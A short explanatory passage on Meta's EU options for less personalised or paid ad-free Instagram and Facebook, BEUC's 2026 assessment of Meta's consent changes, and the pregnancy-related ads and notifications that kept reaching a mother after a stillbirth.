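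Since November 2024, Instagram and Facebook users in the European Union have had a free middle option of "less personalized" advertisements (Chan, 2024, *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*). In January 2026, under pressure from the European Commission, Meta changed how it presents the choice. The consumer organisation BEUC found some improvements in its *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) but concluded that most of the problems remained.

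A less personalised advertisement can still be for a pram, for example if the advertiser wants to reach women of Anna's age. Paying removes the advertisements but leaves the old photographs and recommended videos. No agreement with Meta would have stopped the messages Rhiannon Lawson received after her son was stillborn at 22 weeks in 2025. She told the BBC that pregnancy apps were still sending her milestone notifications and baby shops were offering her discounts.
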